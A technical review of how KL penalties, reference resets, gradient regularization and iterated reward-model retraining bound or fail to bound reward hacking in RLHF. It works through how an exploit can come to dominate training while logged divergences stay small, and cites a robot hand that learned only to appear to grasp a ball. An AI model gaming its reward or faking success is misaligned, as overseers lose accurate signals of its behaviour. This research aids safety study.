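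The theorem also assumes an imitator that can represent the reward-maximizing behaviour. Solomonoff induction includes every program, including one that searches for superhuman plans. A real network trained on human text may give such plans far less probability than 2^−Δ, because it can't compute what they would be. Cohen and colleagues answer that a failure of ideal reasoning should make people worry about learning systems that come closer to the ideal. That seems reasonable, but nobody has measured how the KL divergence needed to switch to reward-maximizing behaviour changes as imitators improve.

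The theorem proves that a policy exists within the KL limit, but training also has to find it, and PPO reinforces only what it samples. A sequence of actions that requires 693 nats of KL would never turn up by chance, so an agent would have to plan its way there or reach it through intermediate steps that are each rewarded. The theorem is therefore more relevant to highly capable agents than to the models in the experiment, which found an exploit that required much less KL.

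Cohen and colleagues write that all cutting-edge language models are KL-regularized to a purely predictive model. That claim was too broad by 2026, because some developers drop the KL penalty when a rule computes the reward. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that best practices for regularization differ for such rewards. A system trained without the penalty lacks even the protection that the theorem calls into question.

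Commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, raised a different objection under *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a post about the paper. One wrote that the approach works until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves, which would require a more direct definition of good and bad. Another defended imitation, arguing that where past rewards are a reasonable guide to new situations, past behaviour probably is too. The reply was that people can recognize a good result, such as a won game of chess or a cure for malaria, even if it took steps no person would have tried. On this view, keeping an AI close to human behaviour gives up too many such results.

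### KL regularization as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) presents a principled case for the KL penalty that holds even if the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring response. Most people wouldn't want a model that always gives the same response, even if it is the best one, and such a model could no longer express uncertainty. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Better exploration or a more accurate reward wouldn't prevent it, because it follows from the objective itself.

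With the KL penalty, training moves the policy toward the reference policy reweighted by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the reweighted policy as the posterior. Maximizing the penalized objective is then variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. Korbak and colleagues support this reading by pointing out that reward maximization degenerates without a KL term, while methods that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work well even when they aren't reinforcement learning. They conclude that minimizing the divergence, rather than maximizing reward, explains the success of RLHF.

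This interpretation is still in use. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again for agents that take many steps. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty amounts to a modest update on the reward. A commenter on the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* concluded that, if people may never give good feedback on complex tasks, staying close to existing data is an important protection against bad feedback.

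Cohen and colleagues' result is compatible with the Bayesian reading, because a posterior can be wrong when its prior or its evidence is flawed. A prior that properly reflects uncertainty gives some probability to behaviour that the trusted people would never show, and a flawed reward can supply false evidence for that behaviour. With a β as small as InstructGPT's, a reward advantage of 0.28 is enough to raise the odds of a response from one in a million to roughly even. The Bayesian reading doesn't determine β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on such choices.

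### How much a safe reward has to specify

If the prior can't be trusted in new situations, a developer might try to supply better evidence. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences a fixed reward would need to contain before a highly capable agent could safely maximize it. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieved them.

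Their argument starts by comparing two robots. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to increase that reward, and people would probably hate the results. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. A follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), replaces the first level with the value people would get if nobody deployed an agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below that level, so it does harm without causing a catastrophe. The silent teacher is much closer to this case than to a catastrophe.

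Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a proxy reward r̂ must contain about the true reward r*:

$$I(r^{*};\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the average true value of maximizing the best reward chosen without any information, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that value. Bern(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the reward has to identify about 1/p good ones as fallbacks.

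With a threshold of 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 equal to 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two responses conveys at most one bit, so providing that much information takes at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require far more information. For an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

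These estimates depend on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. In reality, someone who would hate one blackout would hate most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the multiplier 1/p stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. But a broad group such as "no blackouts this year" may be attainable in nearly every environment, even if each detailed version of it is unlikely. In that case, p and the multiplier are both close to 1. The theorem is therefore more worrying for preferences with many unrelated exceptions than for those that a few broad rules could capture.

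Marklund and colleagues also give a reason to keep the KL penalty. Under what they call Goldilocks' Law, if the baseline policies differ in how good they really are, then for any positive amount of information, however small, there is some proxy reward and some penalty strength with which the agent does better than the harmless baseline. The result doesn't include a way to find the right strength. Its reference is also a set of policies with no information about the world, unlike an imitator trained on human text.

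They interpret KL regularization and early stopping as two ways of limiting how much the agent learns about its environment. In an open-ended run, the agent keeps learning, so a limit that was strict enough at first may become too loose. They consider continually updating the reward a promising alternative but leave open whether this would avert catastrophe.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy changes the reference policy. Their imitator counts an action as safe to copy only to the extent that all the plausible models of the trusted person agree on it. Suppose three equally plausible models of a support worker remain after an unusual request:

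| | Refund the customer | Pass the case on | Wire money elsewhere | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Model B | 50% | 20% | 30% | – |
| Model C | 40% | 60% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |

The ordinary average gives the wire transfer a 10% chance because one model assigns it a high probability, and a policy could amplify that 10%. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. These probabilities add up to 60%, and the imitator leaves the decision to a person the remaining 40% of the time.

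If one of the models correctly describes the trusted person, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than that person would. Every probability ratio in the KL divergence is then at least as large with the imitator as reference as it would be with the person. Writing ν_α for the imitator and μ for the person's true policy,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

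Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, which closes the gap in Proposition 1. Some of the imitator's models can still give positive probability to an action the person would never take, but if the correct model is among them, the minimum across the models is zero. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

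The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It suits an open-ended run unusually well because it learns from the demonstrator as it goes and assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator ever resets. If its probability of asking for help at each step is cubed and the results are added up over all time, the total is finite. Requests therefore become rare, but this result doesn't limit their total number. For example, if the probability fell as t^(−0.34), the sum would be finite and the imitator would still ask about 14,000 times in the first million steps.

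Nobody can yet build this imitator. It has to keep every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the more plausible ones. Guaranteeing a 99% probability that the correct model is included requires α to be below 1% of that model's starting weight. For a program of 1,000 bits that is about 10^−303, so the imitator would have to compare an astronomical number of models, many of which would make different predictions. An obvious approximation is an ensemble of neural networks trained to imitate the same people. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible models. Networks trained on the same data could easily make the same wrong prediction in a new situation.

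Making the imitator more confident wouldn't be a substitute. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports experiments that fixed a reference policy's average action and reduced its uncertainty. As the uncertainty shrank towards zero, the KL terms and training gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed even when the average action was accurate. The pessimistic imitator can also assign so little probability to every action that no policy has a small divergence from it, so the policy must be free to stop and ask.

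A working version would still need people available to answer, and those people would have to avoid the dangerous behaviour themselves. It would also keep the policy close to what they might do. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow performance somewhat beyond human level, but they have no method for getting from there to the best that a superhuman system could achieve.

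## Moving the reference policy so that learning can continue

A fixed reference policy limits how much a model can learn, even if the reward is perfect. Developers can get past this limit by resetting the reference to the current policy, which returns the KL penalty to zero.

### ProRL

The best-documented example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2025 for problems whose answers a program can check. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that was later updated, such training normally stalls after a few hundred steps because the policy's divergence from a fixed reference grows until the KL penalty dominates the objective. Hu, Liu and colleagues, who developed a second version of ProRL, report training for more than 3,000 steps in five domains, compared with a few hundred steps in one domain for conventional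 runs.

Liu, Diao and colleagues describe the recipe in detail in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. For most of the training, they sampled 16 responses to each problem from the policy, at a high temperature to keep them varied. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, which is 1/200 of InstructGPT's.

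They divided the training into eight consecutive runs and tracked scores on a validation set. When these scores fell sharply or stopped improving, they sometimes did a "hard reset", which replaced the reference policy and cleared the optimizer's record of past gradients. The first run ended with unstable training and falling scores. Extending it without a reset caused a sharp drop in the programming score, whereas a reset with otherwise unchanged settings let the scores improve again. Later runs added new data, a penalty for responses that didn't end properly, more responses per problem and a higher limit on response length.

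The final model improved by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming, 25.1 on science, 18.1 on instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The figure for puzzles is partly a matter of formatting, because the original model had put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. (The report also mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but 16,000 GPU hours on 32 GPUs is 500 hours, which would leave at most 18 seconds per step. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* gives the more plausible figure of over 3,000.)

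These gains are good evidence that long training helps, but weaker evidence that resets do, because every reset also cleared the optimizer state and the data and settings changed several times between resets. It is also unclear whether the penalty had been limiting the policy. At a coefficient of 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.01 from the reward, while a correct answer adds 1.

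Resets didn't keep the model improving indefinitely either. *BroRL* (2025) continued the same kind of training from step 3,000 and found that the average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.08, then fell to 62.02. Increasing exploration by raising the number of responses per problem from 16 to 512 brought the score to 62.85 after 134 steps.

### Coverage collapse

There is a theoretical reason why a fixed reference can make learning slow, separate from the ceiling on what it allows. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study how often a policy produces the best responses during training. They define its *response coverage* as

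$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses}\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce a best response, so lower is better. In *coverage collapse*, this number becomes enormous while the average reward keeps rising.

Suppose a policy gives the best response, worth 1, 17% of the time and a good response, worth 0.9, 50% of the time. The remaining probability is spread over thousands of worthless responses, so the average reward is 0.62. REINFORCE, the basic method that PPO builds on, strengthens each response in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The good response gets a boost of 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14, and the best one gets 0.17 × 0.38 = 0.065. Because all the probabilities must add up to 1, the larger boost to the good response makes the best one rarer after a small update, even though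 the average reward increases.

Huang and colleagues prove that this can go very far. They construct problems with a single prompt, a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise and interference between prompts as causes. The original policy needs at most six attempts on average to give a best response. Yet for any ε up to 1/64, there is such a problem in which a run that ends up within ε of the maximum reward must first pass through a policy with

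$$C_\pi=\exp\!\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\big)$$

where Θ hides constant factors. Getting four times closer to the maximum doubles the exponent. The number of training steps grows at least in proportion to C, because a policy that almost never gives the best response learns almost nothing about it.

The result holds for every strength of KL penalty to the original policy. A strong penalty prevents the policy from getting within ε of the maximum, and a penalty weak enough to let it get that close has little effect until the best responses are already exponentially rare.

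Resets avoid the problem by making a strong penalty compatible with continued learning. In each round, the algorithm sets the reference to the latest policy, trains close to the optimum of the penalized objective and then resets. If each round comes close enough to its optimum, the average reward after T rounds is within

$$\frac{\beta\ln(2C_{\mathrm{base}})}{T}$$

of the maximum, where C_base is the original model's coverage. On most prompts, every policy along the way still gives a best response at least half as often as the original model did.

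With C_base at 6, β at 0.2 and 100 rounds, the final reward is within 0.005 of the maximum, and the coverage guarantee holds for at least 79% of prompts. But the theorem requires every round to end within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its optimum, and Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps before moving on. Their proof that practical algorithms can meet the requirement in a reasonable number of steps covers only a simplified model, one that adjusts weights on fixed features, with a reward that is linear in those features. They also treat each response as a single choice, so their results don't yet cover agents that act over many steps.

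The theory is relevant beyond ProRL. Huang and colleagues identify periodic resets in the training procedures for DeepSeek's models and an implicit form of these resets in those for Kimi K1.5 and K2.

Their "best" responses are the ones that earn the most reward in training. If an exploit earns the most, the same theorem guarantees that training will find it. A low starting probability offers little protection, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of C_base. The number of rounds required by the theorem is only about six times as large for an exploit that the original model produces once in a million attempts as for a response that it gives once in six.

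### What repeated resets do to the limit

Suppose each round reaches its optimum, and the reward and β stay the same. The first round multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. The second does the same to the first round's policy, and so on. After k rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}$$

where π₀ is the original model. This is the same policy as a single run would reach with a penalty coefficient of β/k. Ten rounds at 0.2 have the same optimum as one run at 0.02.

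A hack might have an original probability of one in a million and earn a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. If β is 0.2, each round multiplies the odds of the hack by e⁵, or about 148.

| Round | Probability of the hack | KL divergence from that round's reference | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats | 0.0006 nats |
| 2 | 2% | 0.09 nats | 0.19 nats |
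| 3 | 77% | 2.4 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 nats | 13.8 nats |

With a fixed reference, the hack would stay at 0.015% however long training continued. Resetting the reference lets it take over by the third round, although the policy never moves more than 2.4 nats from its reference in any round. The maximum reward is 1, so the penalty would allow up to 5 nats per round. A developer who added up the divergences from the training logs would get about 2.7 nats, a fifth of the actual distance from the original model.

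The policy's divergence from the original model can exceed the sum of its per-round divergences. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the original model, each round has a divergence of σ²/(2β²) from its own reference, but the divergence from the original model after k rounds is k² times that. With σ and β both equal to 1, ten rounds of 0.5 nats each take the policy 50 nats from the original model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes its reference regularly to follow progress "without allowing a single large drift". This is accurate for each round, but many small drifts can still add up to a large one.

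Resets also make mistakes harder to undo. Suppose the developers notice the hack after the third round and correct the reward, so that the hack now earns 0 like every other response. With the original reference, the optimal policy would again produce the hack one time in a million. With the latest policy as reference, it would still produce the hack 77% of the time, because any change would incur a penalty and gain no reward. To make the hack less frequent, the developers would have to give it a lower reward than other responses or restore an older reference.

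Real rounds usually stop before their optimum, so the policy moves less than the formula predicts. In an open-ended run, however, k grows without limit as resets continue, so the effective coefficient β/k approaches zero and the penalty eventually places no effective limit on the policy's distance from the original model. After the first reset, the reference is also a policy that earlier rounds trained on the proxy reward, rather than an imitation of people.

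### When resets raise true reward

The formula describes the policy that training moves toward, but experiments show that how training gets there also matters. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold reward. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, and reset the reference policy every 200 steps. In their instruction-following experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano judged the responses. The table shows how often the model's response beat a reference response.

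| Task and policy | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | – |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | – |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | – |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | – |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
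| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Resets helped three of the four models a lot on summaries. On instructions, they made little difference to the two smaller models and lowered the largest model's result.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether resets simply act as a weaker penalty. By the β/k rule, about five rounds of resets at a coefficient of 0.3 should reach the same policy as a single stage at 0.06. At step 1,200 the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. They then kept the original model as the reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gives each round the same optimum as resets. This worked better than a constant coefficient but not as well as resets.

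They argue that resets lead the policy to *flat* optima, away from the *sharp* peaks in the proxy reward where exploits tend to lie. Sharp peaks are suspicious because a proxy may give two nearly identical responses very different scores when their true quality is similar. Ackermann and colleagues prove that such pairs add at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P$$

to the proxy's average prediction loss, compared with the loss of the true reward. P is the probability of drawing two responses no more than δ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. Their true rewards differ by at most Lδ, and σ is the logistic function. If one pair in ten differs by more than 3 in proxy reward but at most 0.1 in true reward, the proxy's loss is at least 0.037 higher than it should be.

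In each round of a run with the smaller Pythia model, the gradient first spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the proxy's prediction loss on the policy's current responses all fell. The next round therefore began where the proxy was more accurate. This supports the explanation, but because the three measures fell together, it doesn't establish which one caused the others to fall. Ackermann and colleagues found that rounds had to continue well past the point where reward stopped rising, so training with resets takes a lot of compute. Resets also did little for DPO, perhaps because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

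Their result is compatible with the β/k formula. Many policies can have the same proxy reward but different gold rewards, and resets may lead to a better one over a few rounds. If an exploit still earns the most proxy reward, each further round trained to its optimum will increase the exploit's share. The comparison of round lengths ran for only 1,500 steps, or seven full rounds of 200, so it is weak evidence of what happens after hundreds of rounds.

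### Gradient regularization

If flat optima explain the benefit, a developer could aim for them directly. *Gradient regularization* replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient:

$$\max_{\phi}\;J(\phi)-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}J(\phi)\big\|^2$$

Here φ is the policy's weights, J is the average proxy reward, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To optimize this objective, the training program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and computes it again on the same responses. It uses the difference between the two gradients to work out how to change the weights so that the gradient shrinks. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' setups, this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

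Gradient regularization gave the best result for all three models on instruction tasks. It also helped on MATH, a set of competition problems with a rule-based reward. Without any regularization, accuracy on the category of problems where the model initially did worst rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest category kept improving slightly. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest category reached 16.2%, and overall accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without it.

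How the methods rank depends on the quality of the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three reward models. In the repetition with the highest win rates, resets won 42.4% of comparisons, gradient regularization 40.2% and the fixed KL penalty 38.5%. In the one with the lowest, gradient regularization won 28.3%, the fixed penalty 25.1% and resets 22.3%. They report that gradient regularization has the clearest advantage when the reward model is weak, and that resets do slightly better with the most accurate one. This suggests that resets are riskiest when limiting reward hacking matters most, although three repetitions are few.

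In one of the paper's smaller tests, on summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, gradient regularization reached 58.4% at best. If that is the same measure as in the main experiment, it is below both the fixed penalty and resets. The test used a single random seed, and its training settings may have differed.

The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. It also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. Ackermann and colleagues concede that this can fail in mathematics, where one changed digit makes an answer wrong. More importantly for an open-ended run, gradient regularization may lead the policy to safer regions, but it does not limit how far the policy moves from the original model.

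### A permanent anchor to the original model

A developer could combine resets with a second penalty that always measures distance from the original model. Round t would then maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

If the current policy is the original reweighted by e^(a_t r), the optimum of the next round is the original reweighted by e^(a_{t+1} r), where

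$$a_{t+1}=\frac{\beta a_t+1}{\beta+\lambda}$$

As the rounds continue, a approaches 1/λ. The final policy is therefore the one a single run would reach with the original reference and a coefficient of λ, however many resets take place. The resets no longer remove the limit, but they can still change the path training takes to the final policy, which is where Huang and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues both find the benefits.

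In the earlier example, a λ of 0.2 keeps the hack at or below 0.015% forever, while a λ of 0.1 lets it rise to 2% and a λ of 0.05 to 99.8%. The same limits apply to a useful answer that starts at one in a million and earns the same reward. A permanent anchor therefore brings back the ceiling that resets were meant to remove. Neither ProRL nor the algorithm of Huang and colleagues includes a permanent anchor term.

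Some methods keep a partial anchor. Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At each reset, the average replaces the policy, and a new average starts from the original model. This brings the original weights back into every round but loses some of what the policy has just learned. InstructGPT's extra reward for predicting ordinary text also stays in place throughout training, but it protects general language skills more than it restrains behaviour on users' requests.

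An anchor also has to apply to the right prompts. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual KL penalty measures divergence on the current task's data, while forgetting comes from changed behaviour on earlier tasks. A model that now trains only on billing questions could change its medical answers without penalty. Their method approximates the divergence on earlier tasks by tracking how far the weights have moved, so it doesn't need to store old data. In tests with vision-language models of three sizes, it reduced forgetting while the models continued to adapt. However, the behaviour it preserves may include exploits learned on earlier tasks.

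Others think even a moving anchor can be too restrictive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, found that PPO could learn several levels of a video game separately but collapsed when it trained on them in sequence. KL and chi-squared penalties helped, but the researchers argue that a penalty which always grows with distance discourages the large changes that a new task may require. Their alternative compares the policy with several recent versions of itself and, for a probability ratio ρ, charges

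$$\tfrac12\big(1-e^{-(\rho-1)^2}\big)$$

Before weighting, the penalty is 0.32 for doubling a response's probability and at most 0.5 for making it a thousand times as likely. An agent can therefore change its behaviour completely when the world changes, but it can also adopt an exploit that earns enough reward. The safety of such a system thus depends almost entirely on whether the reward is right.

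## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Gao and colleagues trained each proxy reward model only once, while the policy it scored kept changing. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF Deciphered* that reward models score unfamiliar responses inaccurately partly because they are trained on so little feedback.

The best argument for open-ended training is that developers can keep retraining the reward model on new judgements of the current policy's responses. If the policy found an exploit one week, the exploit would appear in the next week's comparisons, people would mark it down, and the new reward model would stop rewarding it. The policy would then never train against one reward model long enough to overoptimize it. A deployed system suits this approach well because it produces new responses to judge for as long as it runs.

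### Iterated RLHF step by step

Iterated RLHF retrains the reward model in rounds. People compare pairs of responses from the current policy, and the developers train a new reward model on these comparisons, usually together with those from earlier rounds. They then optimize a policy against the new reward model, and that policy generates the responses for the next round.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early use of the method, in which Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week with fresh human feedback. According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Anthropic wanted to correct reward models that had seen too few high-scoring responses to judge them reliably. Anthropic restarted the policy from the same supervised model each time,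 so the weekly updates were a series of bounded runs that shared a growing collection of human judgements.

### A formula with no ceiling

Gao and colleagues worked out what their single-run law predicts for this procedure. Suppose training covers a total distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Every round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up the k gains gives

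$$R_k(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

Retraining contributes the last term, βd ln k. In the earlier illustration, where α/β was 2.5, a single run lost all of its gain at a distance of about 12.2. Two rounds covering the same total distance would end with about 1.9 times the single run's peak gain.

The best distance for k rounds follows from setting the slope of this formula to zero:

$$d_{\text{peak}}(k)=k\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}(k)=k\,\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

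Each round raises the gold reward to a peak, and the next round starts a new curve from there. After k rounds, the peak gold reward is k times that of a single round, with no upper limit as rounds are added. The KL divergence from the original model grows with k², so in the illustration the peak after ten rounds is at about 2,000 nats instead of 20.

The formula depends on two assumptions that Gao and colleagues call simplifying: α and β stay the same in every round, and distances add up across rounds. They base the second assumption on how the KL divergence grew in their experiments. This second assumption holds exactly in the previous section's example with normally distributed rewards, where k rounds multiplied the divergence by k² and therefore the distance by k.

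The lack of a ceiling depends mainly on the first assumption, that the coefficients stay constant, which makes improvements as easy to find in the hundredth round as in the first. This can't continue if quality has an upper limit. An assistant that already solves 95% of its users' problems can solve at most the remaining 5%. The assumption that distances add up matters less, because without it k equal gains would still total k times one gain, only at a different total distance. Gao and colleagues also expect the law to break down when rounds become very short, so for a given distance the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

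Some errors also remain however many times the reward model is retrained. Retraining reduces the loss that the β term describes but not the loss in the α term, which includes the optimization wasted on selecting for noise. Mistakes in the labels can also remain. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. If raters can't see the difference, a reward model trained on more of their judgements learns the same mistake, perhaps more precisely. This problem can't appear in Gao and colleagues' experiments because a gold reward model supplies the labels, which therefore match the gold reward by design.

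### Four rounds in practice

Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint, and then ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.0001). They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

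They varied what each round took over from earlier ones:

| Carried over | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's only; a sample from every round; all of them | All of them |
| Reward models | The latest only; the average of all scores; the lowest score; an average of the weights | Little difference with the smaller reward model |
| Starting policy | The latest policy; a blend of that policy and the one its round began with; the original supervised model | The original supervised model |

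Retraining helped. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences with every way of combining the comparisons, provided each round restarted from the supervised model. Using all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, although training the reward model then takes more compute each round. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than those of the first round, so more data can't be the whole explanation. Training on responses from an optimized policy seems to make the reward model more accurate in the region where its errors matter.

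Combining several reward models brought little benefit when each had 70 million parameters. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of 160-million-parameter models, or taking the lowest score, worked almost as well as pooling all the comparisons.

The gains shrank over successive rounds and levelled off after about three. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every design. These results are evidence against constant coefficients, but they come from small models and few comparisons. The gains may have levelled off partly because the proxy already agreed closely with the gold reward, which left less to correct.

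The choice of starting policy matters most for open-ended training. A live system that never restarts always continues from the latest policy, the option that did worst. Policies trained this way overoptimized in the first two rounds and had an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round, even with the same method of sampling past comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the continued policies partly to falling entropy, meaning their responses had become too uniform for further training to change much. A better reward model can lower the reward for bad behavior, but training can only reinforce an alternative if the policy produces one. Blended starting policies improved steadily, but blending couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most.

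Gao and colleagues' formula describes the option that failed, because its distances add up only if each round begins where the last one ended. But the failure isn't an entirely fair test of the formula, which gives unlimited growth only if every round stops at its peak. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps, often past the peak. They conclude that early stopping is important for any method that doesn't restart from the supervised model, so retraining the reward model didn't remove the need for it.

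The most robust design returns to bounded runs. Developers can inspect the policy from each round before it replaces the previous one. For the next round, they discard the weights and start again from the original model, keeping the comparisons to carry forward what the system has learned. Every policy therefore has to relearn everything within one run, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the restarts limit what further optimization could achieve.

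Retraining might in principle settle on a *performatively stable* reward model, one that wouldn't change if developers optimized a policy against it and retrained it on the results. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees fast convergence to such a model under three conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally violates this condition because a slight change in reward can make a different response the best one. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the policy could keep finding new loopholes as retraining closes old ones. Four rounds are too few to tell whether this would happen in a long run.

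### How much data each further improvement needs

Even if retraining works perfectly, it needs new judgements. Aouad and colleagues combine their ceilings from KL divergence and from data into one law, in which the best achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

up to constants, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. With few comparisons, a larger KL budget adds only opportunities to exploit the proxy. With a tight KL budget, the policy can't use further comparisons. In theory this growth is attainable as well as unavoidable, because Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and proxies whose gains come within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling when both budgets are large.

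They tested the part of the law about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats).

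With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are practically tied, and ln M fitted slightly better when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than the alternatives. Peak gain therefore clearly grows logarithmically or more slowly than a power of the data, but the square root is less certain. The result also held when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, which imitates the optimum of a KL-penalized run. They didn't train any policies or use human labels, and they list both as future work.

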